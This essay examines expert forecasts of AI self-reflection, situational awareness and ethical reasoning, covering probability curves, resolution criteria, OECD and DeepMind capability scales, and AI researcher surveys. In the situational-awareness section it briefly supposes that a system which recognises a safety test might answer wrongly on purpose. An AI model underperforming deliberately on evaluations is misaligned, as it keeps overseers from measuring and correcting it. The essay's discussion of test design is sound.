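# Expert forecasts of machine self-reflection, situational awareness and ethical reasoning, and how to judge them

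## What the forecasts claim and how to read them

A timeline claim is a statement that artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some ability by a certain date or within a certain period, or that it never will. AI researchers, company executives and professional forecasters make such claims, and newspapers and governments repeat them. Most concern machines that could do any intellectual work a person can do. Others concern abilities that people tend to treat as marks of a mind, such as knowing oneself or telling right from wrong. A typical claim, given here as a composite rather than a quotation, might be "AI will master self-reflection, situational awareness and ethical reasoning within 10 to 50 years."

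A forecast that AI will master self-reflection, situational awareness and ethical reasoning in "10 to 50 years" would be hard to check later. A system might "master" ethical reasoning by giving sensible verdicts on textbook dilemmas, or by advising well on cases nobody has written up, and decades could separate the two. The range could be one researcher's hunch or the gap between the earliest and latest estimates on a panel. Someone who is 55 per cent sure and someone who is 95 per cent sure could also use the same words. If the forecast was made in 2026, almost nothing could prove it wrong before 2076. If a system showed all three abilities in 2030, the forecast would strictly be false, because ten years would not have passed, but few people would hold that against the forecaster.

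The range itself deserves some suspicion. In a 2016 review of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, Luke Muehlhauser suggested that people with no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because ten years feels like the soonest reasonable answer when there is no clear path and anything beyond fifty feels overconfident. He called this a conjecture and proposed checking it against old forecasts of space flight or quantum computers. If he is right, the range in the specimen claim may carry very little information about AI. His own range for machines able to do most human jobs was wider, at 10 to 120 years, and he gave a confidence level for it of 70 per cent.

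### A forecast as a curve

A usable forecast gives a probability for each date. For example, a researcher in 2026 might estimate how likely it is that, by each of several years, some AI system will have passed a particular test of self-reflection with a pass mark fixed in advance.

| By the end of | Ines's cumulative probability |
|---|---|
| 2031 | 10% |
| 2036 | 25% |
| 2046 | 50% |
| 2056 | 62% |
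| 2076 | 75% |
| 2126 | 82% |
| ever | 85% |

These probabilities are cumulative. Each figure is the chance that the event will have happened by that year, so the curve can never fall. Her median is 2046, the year in which the curve reaches 50 per cent. She thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then, but she isn't predicting that it will happen in that particular year.

"Within 10 to 50 years" means between 2036 and 2076. Ines puts 50 per cent of her probability on that period, 25 per cent before it, and 25 per cent after it or on "never". A colleague could agree with her about both ends and still place his median in 2070. The range therefore gives no median, and taking its midpoint, thirty years, would misreport both forecasts. Real forecasts are just as spread out. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 gave a combined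 forecast for human-level machine intelligence that passes 10 per cent in 2034, 50 per cent in 2060 and 90 per cent in 2107. Counted from 2019, "10 to 50 years" covers a little over half of that forecast's probability.

The last row of the table gives "never" a 15 per cent probability. Ines might think machines can't have the ability, expect people to stop trying, or fear that a catastrophe will end the work. Without a "never" option, she would have to assign that 15 per cent to dates. If she spread it over them in proportion, her median would move from 2046 to about 2043. A forecaster who gives "never" 55 per cent has no median year. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a poll that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom began in 2012. They asked by what year respondents would see a 10, 50 and 90 per cent probability of high-level machine intelligence, and let them tick "never"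 for each. For her event, Ines would write 2031 for 10 per cent and 2046 for 50 per cent, and tick "never" for 90 per cent, because her cumulative probability only reaches 85 per cent.

The same beliefs can take the form of a hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Writing F(t) for the cumulative probability by the end of year t, the hazard in that year is

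$$h(t) = \frac{F(t) - F(t-1)}{1 - F(t-1)}$$

A constant hazard of 3 per cent a year gives a cumulative probability of 1 − 0.97ⁿ after n years. This is 26 per cent after ten years, passes 50 per cent in the twenty-third and reaches 78 per cent after fifty, fairly close to Ines's figures. But under any constant hazard the cumulative probability approaches 100 per cent, which leaves no probability for "never". Ines gives "never" 15 per cent, so her hazard must fall towards zero. It averages about 4 per cent a year between 2036 and 2046 and about 2 per cent between 2056 and 2076, which makes sense for someone who thinks that long failure would suggest a permanent obstacle.

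Hazard rates also explain why a forecast that keeps slipping may be less flawed than it looks. Suppose no system has passed the test by the end of 2036. Ines removes the 25 per cent she had placed on the years gone by and rescales the rest. The probability she gives to the next ten years is now 25 out of 75, or a third, and her new median falls in about 2057. Her median was twenty years away in 2026 and is twenty-one years away in 2036, although she has learned only that the event has not happened yet. Muehlhauser, judging by eye from a chart of published predictions, thought that the median forecast of human-level AI had slipped by about one year per calendar year. Some of this kind of slipping may come from the same arithmetic, although critics often take it as proof of self-deception.

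### The abilities, and what it would mean to have them

A machine's self-reflection is its ability to examine and correctly report its own knowledge, reasoning and internal states. Situational awareness is a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, and its use of that knowledge. For example, a system that can tell a safety test from an ordinary conversation has some situational awareness. Ethical reasoning means recognising the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them and giving reasons for a judgement. Forecasters often add human-level understanding, which is a grasp of meaning and of the world that carries over to new cases as well as a person's does.

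With each of these abilities, it is easy to confuse doing the thing, doing it by the right internal process, and having an experience while doing it. For example, a system might answer a hundred medical questions and then mark the answers it has probably got wrong. If it marks the right ones, it performs well at one part of self-reflection, however it chose them. It may have drawn on its own internal state while answering. Or it may have learned from its training text that everyone finds questions about rare diseases hard, in which case an outsider with the same knowledge could have marked the answers equally well, and the system has not examined itself. Neither possibility settles whether the system felt any doubt. That is a question about subjective experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system.

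*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Alan Turing, 1950) lists things that people said no machine would ever do, including "tell right from wrong" and "be the subject of its own thought". Turing replied to the second claim that a machine could help to write its own programs, or predict the effects of changing its own structure, and that this was a prospect for the near future. By such a minimal definition, machines probably achieved self-reflection decades ago.

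Turing also quoted Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, who would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied by proposing an oral examination, in which the machine would be asked why its first line compares someone to a summer's day and whether a winter's day would do as well. Examiners use the same method to find out whether a student has learned something "parrot fashion". Such questioning gives fair evidence about the process behind the answers, because stock answers run out, but much weaker evidence of experience. Turing conceded that there is some mystery about consciousness, but held that nobody had to solve it before answering his own question.

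Turing also noticed that explaining a machine's method seldom wins over doubters, who tend to find any mechanical method "rather base". In 2050, two people judging the specimen claim could likewise agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it reflects. Performance is the easiest of these matters to forecast. Muehlhauser argues that, for technology in general, economic incentives favor a capability more strongly than any one way of achieving it, so long-range forecasts of what machines can do are probably safer than forecasts of how they will do it. Surveys need to ask about subjective experience separately. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey that did, and that also asked how likely it is that AI systems will never have such experience.

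### From Turing's guess to regular surveys

Turing's forecast is better specified than most that followed. He thought "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits play this game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The 70 per cent is a pass mark that requires the machine to fool the interrogator at least three times in ten, though readers sometimes mistake it for Turing's confidence in the forecast. He never gave a probability that machines would reach that mark by 2000, so an observer could check whether the forecast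 came true but could not score his confidence. He also made a looser prediction, that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction, and it is hard to say what would have refuted that.

Donald Michie, who directed machine-intelligence research at Edinburgh, ran the first known poll of a group two decades later. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, traces it through the archives to a small conference at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in June 1972. Michie gave the participants two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last, and asked them to estimate, on a scale from five to fifty years, when machines would have roughly adult human intelligence. He then sent the questions to sixty-seven British and American computer scientists. Michie (1973) published the answers in the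 *Nature* article *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, where he warned that such predictions lacked an objective basis and that he could only record samples of subjective opinion.

According to *Michie Survey*, by AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on when advanced AI might arrive, the replies split about evenly between twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty. The median reply was therefore fifty years, or 2022, but this figure is imprecise. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) counts sixty-three respondents and apparently only five possible answers, so people who thought thirty-five years may have rounded up to fifty. Later accounts have also confused who took part. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) says Michie polled the audience of a lecture series at University College London, but Michie's article mentions the lectures only as the origin of the article itself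 and describes the respondents as people working in or close to machine intelligence. The discrepancy matters because a lecture audience may not have been experts.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research and a participant at Lake Como, preferred to give no date. In a letter from Stanford University in April 1972, he told Michie he would argue at Lake Como that it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than humans in every way, but that nobody knew how long this would take because some fundamental discoveries had yet to be made. Respondents can't give that answer on a questionnaire that offers only years and "never".

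*Forecasting Transformative AI* counts eleven further surveys between 2006 and 2019. Regular polling of machine-learning researchers began in 2016, when 352 of them answered the questions in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). More rounds followed in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The polls mainly concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the questionnaire defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

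### When the answers date from

Opinion about AI now changes so fast that a forecast can be out of date within a year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) found that the 50 per cent date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Researchers in 2022 also expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, but *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, judges that it could do so by 2024 at the latest. The review also tracks forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with human-like general ability, on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. In 2020 the median forecast there was fifty years away. By February 2026 it was 2033, two years later than it had been twelve months before, though whether the forecast moved earlier or later during 2025 and early 2026 depends on which dates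 are compared.

In *Will AI ever reach human-level intelligence?*, The Conversation put that question to five experts and described AGI as still to come. All five said yes, but a "yes" to "ever" gives no date or probability. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego reports that four scholars there later argued in *Nature*, seventy-five years after Turing's paper, that AGI had already arrived. The two groups evidently differ on what counts as AGI.

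A publication date can also mislead readers about when a forecast was made. The copy of Müller and Bostrom's results dated 2025 reports opinions from a poll that began in 2012. A forecast of "10 to 50 years" made in 2012 meant 2022 to 2062, and several years of that period have already passed.

### Taking a claim apart

To judge a claim like the specimen, a reader first needs to define the event clearly enough that someone could tell whether it had happened. "Master" has to be replaced by a test with a pass mark. The reader can then look up the question the experts actually answered, which often concerned something else, usually high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The next things to check are how the question was worded, who replied, and how many separate curves were combined into one.

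It is worth arguing with the experts' reasons only after that, because otherwise the reader may end up refuting the case for a date that nobody gave. The record of earlier forecasts then helps the reader decide how far to trust this one, and tests of current systems show how far they are from the predicted event, or occasionally that one has already reached it. The reader can then draw a curve like Ines's, reserve some probability for "never", and write next to it the rule for deciding whether the event has happened.

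## Defining each ability so that a forecast can be checked

A forecast's resolution criteria are the rules, written in advance, for deciding whether it came true. For the specimen claim, they have to specify which systems count (any laboratory prototype, or only products that people can use), the task, the pass mark, the judges and the deadline for passing. They also have to cover accidents, such as the test questions leaking into a system's training data or the organisation that runs the test closing. Otherwise, forecasters will end up arguing about what they meant.

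The example claim also joins three abilities with "and". A forecaster who gives each ability a 60 per cent chance by 2046 might give all three together anything from 0 to 60 per cent, depending on how the abilities are correlated. If they were independent, the figure would be about 22 per cent. Each ability therefore needs its own question.

### Situational awareness

Long before AI researchers took up the phrase, Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, defined situation awareness in 1995 as perceiving the elements of one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean and projecting what they will do next. For example, a pilot perceives a falling fuel gauge, comprehends that there is a leak and projects that the aircraft won't reach its destination. Endsley also devised a test in which the experimenter freezes a flight simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks the pilot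 what was happening and what was about to happen. By this definition, machines have had some situational awareness for decades. The collision-avoidance equipment on airliners detects nearby aircraft, works out which are converging and predicts when they will be closest.

AI-safety researchers use "situational awareness" to mean a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. For a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, this includes the date its training data end. Collision-avoidance equipment has no such knowledge, and a chatbot might have all of it and still fail Endsley's test in a cockpit. Two forecasters could disagree by half a century about when machines will have situational awareness because one of them trained as an ergonomist and uses Endsley's definition.

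A criterion for the AI-safety sense might require a system to label 1,000 sessions, half real use and half safety tests made to resemble it, and get at least 80 per cent right. Guessing would get about half right. The definition also covers using such knowledge, so a fuller criterion would add tasks where the right action depends on it. For example, a system that cannot send reminders should not promise to send one tomorrow. A pass would be good evidence of the ability, but a failure would be weaker evidence against it, because a system that recognised the test might mislabel sessions on purpose.

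### Ethical reasoning

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, sorted machines into four classes in 2006. Ethical-impact agents are machines whose use has moral consequences, regardless of how they work internally. Moor's example was the robot jockeys that replaced enslaved boys in Qatar's camel races. Implicit ethical agents have safe or honest behavior built into their design, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents represent moral considerations and reason with them, much as a chess program represents positions and works out moves. Full ethical agents also make and justify moral judgments as an adult does, and Moor associated this class with consciousness, intentionality and free will.

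Machines have been implicit agents for decades, so a forecast that they will "master ethics" is out of date if it means that, and it may be impossible to check if it means full agents. "Ethical reasoning" fits explicit agents best, but language models are hard to classify. Moor had in mind programs whose principles are represented in a form that a programmer could point to. A language model can write a careful moral argument although nobody knows where, or whether, it stores the principles. A forecaster has to decide whether good written reasons count as ethical reasoning, and they probably should if the question is about performance.

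The pass mark for ethical reasoning is harder to set than the one for situational awareness, because thoughtful people reach different verdicts on the same case. One way around this is to test the parts of the definition separately. Ethicists could write 200 new cases and list beforehand the morally relevant features of each, and the system would have to find most of them. Testers could then change one detail of a case and see whether the system's judgment changes. It usually should if a patient's refusal of treatment becomes consent, but not if only the patient's name changes. Judges could also compare the system's reasons with those of practising ethicists, without knowing who wrote which. These tests wouldn't show that the system behaves well, because it is possible to reason well about ethics and still act badly. A forecast of ethical conduct would need its own criteria.

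### Human-level understanding

Human-level understanding has to carry over to new cases, so a criterion can compare how much accuracy people and systems lose when familiar problems take an unfamiliar form. Suppose people score 80 per cent on the familiar versions and 74 on the altered ones, while a system scores 95 and 70. The system would fail because it loses 25 points while people lose 6, even though it does better on the familiar problems. Researchers disagree about whether a system that passed would really understand anything, so a forecaster should say whether the forecast is about the score or about real understanding.

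### Self-reflection

Self-reflection covers several skills that come apart in practice. The easiest to measure is calibrated confidence. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions. It states 90 per cent confidence in 600 of its answers and gets 510 of them right, which is 85 per cent. It states 60 per cent in the other 400 and gets 260 right, which is 65 per cent. A common measure of calibration error averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

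$$0.6 \times |0.90 - 0.85| + 0.4 \times |0.60 - 0.65| = 0.05$$

The calibration error is 5 percentage points. But a system with the same 770 right answers could state 77 per cent confidence in each of its 1,000 answers and have no calibration error, even though its confidence would give no sign of which answers were wrong. A sensible criterion therefore also covers how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

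Accurate self-report is broader than introspection. It covers a system's correct statements about its abilities, its habits and how it reached an answer. A system can make such statements without introspection. For example, it might correctly flag its doubtful medical answers using only common knowledge about which questions are hard. Introspection requires the report to depend on the system's own internal states. Testers can look for it by changing an internal state and seeing whether the report changes to match. They can also check whether a system predicts its own behavior better than an equally capable outsider who has read the same records.

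A list of abilities can easily end up including subjective experience. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a taxonomy of language models' skills, defines metacognition (roughly, thinking about one's own thinking) as something observable, but its list of subskills includes "subjective feelings and judgments that accompany cognition." Testers can compare a system's judgments with its results, but no test yet gives them comparable access to its feelings, so an entry that covers both can't serve as a criterion.

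### The OECD's scales

The OECD has made the most ambitious attempt by a public body to put such abilities on a scale. In June 2025 it published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, which cover nine abilities: language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; handling objects; and the all-round intelligence of robots. Thirty-two experts wrote the technical chapters and another 25 reviewed them. Each ability has five levels, from problems that AI solved long ago to performance that matches every aspect of the human ability. The OECD used test results where they existed and expert judgment where they didn't, and it finalised the ratings in November 2024.

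Self-reflection falls mostly under the metacognition and critical thinking scale. No indicator covers situational awareness, although the social-interaction scale includes a related ability, a system's sense of identity. The OECD describes the levels of these two scales roughly as follows.

| Level | Metacognition and critical thinking | Social interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Handles familiar, clearly stated tasks and recognises obvious limits | Follows scripts, with fixed memory, and detects that someone is present |
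| 2 | Copes with some ambiguity and missing information by monitoring its understanding and making measured guesses | Recalls past events and adapts slightly, tells individuals apart and detects emotion from tone and context |
| 3 | Combines familiar and unfamiliar ideas and critically evaluates its own knowledge | Reads body language, infers intentions and keeps a consistent but evolving personality |
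| 4 | Regulates its thinking and calibrates its confidence on ambiguous problems in unfamiliar fields | Understands motives and group roles, and can judge when to interrupt |
| 5 | Manages long, overlapping tasks and decides when to delegate, improve itself or give up | Fits into any social setting, with deep emotional understanding and unlimited memory |
| Rating, November 2024 | 2 | 2 |

The OECD explains its rating for metacognition by saying that the best language models could monitor their understanding and adjust their approach, but struggled to take in unfamiliar information or evaluate their own knowledge. The same rating can cover very different systems. For social interaction, the OECD gave level 2 both to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and to Sony's robot dog AIBO. GPT-4o had a strong social memory but no body or sense of identity, while AIBO had a body and a basic identity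 but was much weaker at social problem solving.

The OECD's scales would need tightening before a forecaster could ask when AI will reach level 5. In one chapter the OECD requires a system to have "most aspects" of a level, but in another it says that a system at a given level can simulate all of them. The chapter with the full metacognition scale puts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at "levels 2-3", while the overview puts the best language models at 2. The example task for level 5 is also much easier than the level's description. An assistant must find a computer file whose name refers to an eclipse or something similar, email it to a man called Jason, and decide for itself what to do if no file quite fits. A system could do this and still be very bad at running a long project.

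We can also learn little about introspection from the evidence behind the metacognition rating. José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen, who wrote that scale for the OECD, tried it on three existing tests. In one, the test-taker judges whether a given fact is likely to be knowable, which someone could do without knowing anything about themselves. Hernández-Orallo and Chen acknowledge that real metacognition is hard to distinguish from rules of thumb, and that tests often don't separate a task's difficulty from its need for self-monitoring. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) has the same problem. Its rubric grades questions from 0 to 5+ by how much they require someone to monitor or regulate their thinking, but the upper levels also include evaluating complex ideas and spotting fallacies, which may have nothing to do with one's own thinking.

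The levels also don't measure distance in time. The OECD put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones, so ratings of 2 and 3 were partly a result of how it built the scales. The same weakness can belong to different levels on different scales. The experts expected language models to stop making things up at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but placed critical evaluation of one's own knowledge at level 3 of the metacognition scale. Because the levels are unevenly spaced, the seventy years AI took to reach level 2 are not a sound basis for forecasting that it needs another hundred to reach level 5.

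The OECD has no separate scale for ethics. Its problem-solving scale includes ethics at level 3, where systems can handle moral problems described to them directly, and at level 5, where they must navigate ethical challenges in complex real situations. But level 3 also includes word problems in mathematics and medicine, so a rating on this scale is weak evidence of ethical ability. The robotics scale treats ethical issues as one of six dimensions of difficulty, and at level 5 a robot must refuse tasks that conflict with legal or moral guidelines. A robot could manage many such refusals as what Moor calls an implicit agent, by following limits its designers built in.

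The OECD (2025) included a draft indicator of consciousness in its technical report but left it out of the trial release. Bortolaso (2025), in *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, a summary on a European Union website, nevertheless counts it as a tenth indicator. Readers who rely on that summary might think the OECD has an official scale for machine consciousness, when it has published only a draft.

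The ratings are now almost two years old. OECD's *From PISA to AI*, a blog post by the team behind the indicators, deferred systems such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, to the next edition and promised an update in early 2026. There is no sign of revised ratings as of October 2026. A newer OECD paper, described in Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, separately compares the nine indicators with the demands of different occupations. Saying today that AI is "at level 2" in metacognition therefore repeats a judgment about the systems of 2024.

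### Google DeepMind's framework

In March 2026 Google DeepMind proposed comparing AI systems with people who take the same tests. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten faculties, including metacognition. They split metacognition into knowledge of one's own abilities and habits, monitoring (which includes calibrated confidence and noticing errors), and control (using what one notices to correct a mistake or change strategy). They define every faculty by what a system accomplishes and leave open how it does so. They also note that self-knowledge could count as "a special case of world knowledge." A system that had learned about its weaknesses from other people's reports would therefore get credit without having introspected. This is reasonable for measuring performance, but a forecast of introspection needs a stricter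 test.

Under this procedure, testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The questions are private, and an independent party checks the results. Testers then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues also want the people to have the same tools as the system. They warn that a memory test becomes a test of searching if the system can look things up online.

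With this procedure a forecaster can replace "human-level" with a number. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. Less than half of adults would meet that standard themselves. If people's scores on the ten faculties were independent, only about one adult in a thousand would meet it. The real share would be higher, because scores on mental tests tend to rise and fall together. A forecast of "above the median on metacognition" could easily come true years before a forecast of "above the median on all ten faculties".

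Like the OECD, the framework does not treat ethical reasoning as a separate faculty. Social cognition includes following social norms, but also deception and persuasion, which count as abilities whether or not anyone should use them. Burnell and colleagues treat alignment with human values as a propensity, something a system tends to do rather than something it can do, and leave a full account of propensities for later. Situational awareness isn't a separate faculty either, although self-knowledge covers part of it.

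The framework can't yet be used to settle any forecasts, because many of the tests don't exist. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) launched a public competition to build the evaluations when they announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*. A forecaster who uses the framework now would have to write "or the nearest published equivalent" into the question and name someone to decide what that is.

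### Three criteria for self-reflection

Ines, the imaginary researcher whose curve gave AI a 25 per cent chance of passing a test of self-reflection by 2036, could have had very different tests in mind. A weak one might read: "By the end of 2036, an AI system that answers 1,000 general-knowledge questions and states its confidence in each answer will be more confident, on average, in its right answers than in its wrong ones." Some system has probably met this already, since the OECD credited GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with basic confidence calibration and a difference of any size would be enough. Ines's 25 per cent would be far too low for this test.

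A moderately demanding criterion could read: "By the end of 2036, a publicly available AI system will meet two conditions in tests that an independent organisation runs on unpublished questions. It will distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones better than the median adult in a representative sample, with a calibration error of no more than 5 points. It will also predict its own answers in 1,000 new situations at least 10 percentage points more accurately than any of three other systems that have studied the same records of its behavior."

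The comparison with other systems tests for introspection. If an outsider with the same records predicts equally well, there is no reason to think the system used private information. The outsiders must be at least as capable as the system under test, because otherwise it might win just by being better at prediction. The test also needs enough situations to distinguish a real difference from chance. If the system predicts 70 per cent of its answers and the best outsider 60 per cent, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points with 1,000 situations, so chance is a poor explanation. With only 50 situations it would be about 10 points, as large as the gap itself. The criterion also passes a system that works out its answer internally and then describes it. A sceptic might object that this hardly counts as examining oneself, and anyone who disagrees with the criterion can say so before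 the test and write a different question.

The strong criterion is this: "By the end of 2076, an AI system will truly reflect on itself, aware of its own thoughts as a person is." Many people would say that this is what they meant all along, but there may be no way to check it in 2076. Suppose a system then discusses its thoughts fluently and passes every test above. A believer would take this as proof, while a doubter would say that the system had learned to talk this way from human writing. Further conversation would only give them more of the same evidence. Examining the system's internal workings would help only if people agreed which workings go with experience. They could come to agree, which would make the question decidable, but nobody can promise that by a given date. The forecasters could agree to accept a vote of philosophers, but they would then be forecasting what philosophers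 will believe.

### Does the test replace the ability?

One objection to the middling criterion is that it concerns a test score rather than self-reflection, and developers who know about the test can train for it. A system might learn to predict its own answers without having insight into anything else about itself. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, warning that a test may fail to isolate the faculty it is meant to measure and that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to real-world performance. The objection seems right to me when applied to any single test.

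The objection that a test misses part of an ability is a weak reason to leave a forecast vague. If nobody has defined "master", a forecaster can dismiss a pass as not real mastery, or respond to failures by saying that mastery takes other forms. A forecast that fits every outcome doesn't help a school or a government plan. Critics of a test can also usually say what it misses. If they think a system would fail in unfamiliar situations, the next version of the criterion can include some. After several rounds of this, the remaining objections are mostly about subjective experience, which needs a separate question anyway.

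Forecasters can also put a number on the gap between the test and the ability. Ines gives a 50 per cent chance that some system will pass her test by 2046. She might add a 60 per cent chance that, if one does, a panel of psychologists and philosophers chosen in advance will agree that it can examine and correctly report its own internal states. If none passes, she might give a 10 per cent chance that the panel will find the ability in some system anyway. Her probability for a favorable verdict is then

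$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.35$$

or 35 per cent. The panel could be wrong, but its vote would be on record, so she could score that forecast too. If she later learned that developers were training their systems on the test, she could raise the 50 per cent and lower the 60.

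## What surveys of experts have found

Surveys of AI researchers mostly cover when machines will be able to do all human work, and a few cover when machines will have experiences. Anyone who wants an expert date for self-reflection, situational awareness or ethical reasoning usually has to use the answer to one of these questions instead, so the exact wording the experts saw matters.

### Human-level ability

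Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They report in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* that the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050, and a nine-in-ten chance by 2075. A forecast of "10 to 50 years" made in 2012 would have ended in 2062, after the dates given for an even chance but 13 years before the date given for a nine-in-ten chance.

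AI Impacts also asks about HLMI, but defines it as machines that outdo human workers at every task. In the question, reproduced in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore any advantage that comes purely from being human, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to consider whether such machines could exist, not whether anyone would use them. Respondents must also assume that science continues without major disruption, so a researcher who expects a world war in 2035 must leave it out of the forecast. The same people would presumably give a later date for when they expect to encounter such a machine, since that date would also depend on disruptions and on whether anyone chose to use the technology.

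In 2022, AI Impacts wrote to half of the researchers who had published at either of two large machine-learning conferences the year before, and 738 replied. In 2023, it wrote to researchers who had published in six conferences and journals, offering them $50 for a survey that took roughly 16 minutes. It got 2,778 replies, from about 15 per cent of the people it reached. It kept the questions nearly the same as in 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the answers are fairly comparable.

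Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the year by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50 per cent chance of arriving moved only from 2061 to 2060. About fourteen months later, it had fallen to 2047. The 2022 and 2023 surveys also asked about 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to winning the Putnam mathematics competition, but the dates for these came forward by only one year on average. Researchers probably hadn't based their new HLMI forecasts on their forecasts for the tasks. They may have been reacting to ChatGPT, which came out between the two surveys, or they may have decided that the last obstacles to HLMI were smaller than they had thought. The survey results don't show which explanation is right.

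A smaller group of respondents first estimated when machines could take over four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then thought of a job likely to be among the last, and finally gave a date for full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 2022 survey put a 50 per cent chance of FAOL at 2164, and the 2023 survey put it at 2116. For the 2016 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives 2136 in its text and 2138 in a table. In all three rounds FAOL came more than sixty years after HLMI. This is odd, because a machine that could do every task better than any worker could presumably do every job. AI Impacts doesn't know why the dates differ so much.

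AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The 50 per cent date was now 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. In eight years, the expected wait for HLMI had fallen from 45 years to 18. Portfolio gives 2059 rather than 2060 for the 2022 round, a negligible difference.

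These answers were 21 months old when they were published. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, gives the same dates for the survey and its publication. Because of the delay, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review written for decision-makers, gave 2047 in April 2026 as the result of the most recent large survey. That was the latest published figure, but researchers in a newer survey had answered 2042 sixteen months before the review.

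AI Impacts defined FAOL by what machines could be built to do, and told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The same review describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would largely explain the late date if it were right. Some respondents may have considered adoption despite the instruction. The review also compares the survey with prediction markets and models based on computing power, whose central estimates fall in the 2030s.

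In 2023 AI Impacts also estimated timelines less directly, by asking respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If the pace stayed constant, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, or 2042. The wait might be shorter, since 60 per cent of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. However, one area reaching human level is a much smaller event than all of them doing so, and may be easier for respondents to judge.

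AI Impacts' rounds have been more than a year apart, so they can be slow to detect a change of opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes this survey, in which computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public answer questions about AI's future capabilities, adoption and effects. AI Impacts invites only people who publish research on AI.

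A poll much smaller than AI Impacts' produced much earlier dates. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, Cybernews, a computer security news site, questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to research on AI. It described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed. Another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and 19.4 per cent in three to five. The median answer was therefore three to five years, or 2029 to 2031. Only 3.9 per cent thought AGI was impossible.

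Each respondent in this poll picked a period and gave no probabilities, so the middle answer is only loosely comparable with a 50 per cent date. More than half thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, as Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* also reports, yet nearly half thought it was here or at most two years away. These two groups could be almost entirely separate, in which case the middle answer describes neither of them very well.

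### Explaining decisions, and the systems of 2043

The 2023 AI Impacts survey came close to asking about self-reflection when it asked whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choice. AI Impacts used "true reasons" to mean that the AI "correctly explains its internal decision-making process in a way humans can understand". To do that, a system must examine its own reasoning and report it correctly, which is a large part of what self-reflection means here. A true explanation would count even if the decision was bad.

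Most researchers were doubtful. Twenty-six per cent called it very unlikely (below a 10 per cent chance) and 35 per cent called it unlikely (10 to 40 per cent). Another 20 per cent gave even odds, 15 per cent thought it likely and 5 per cent thought it very likely. As of October 2026, the forecast is still open.

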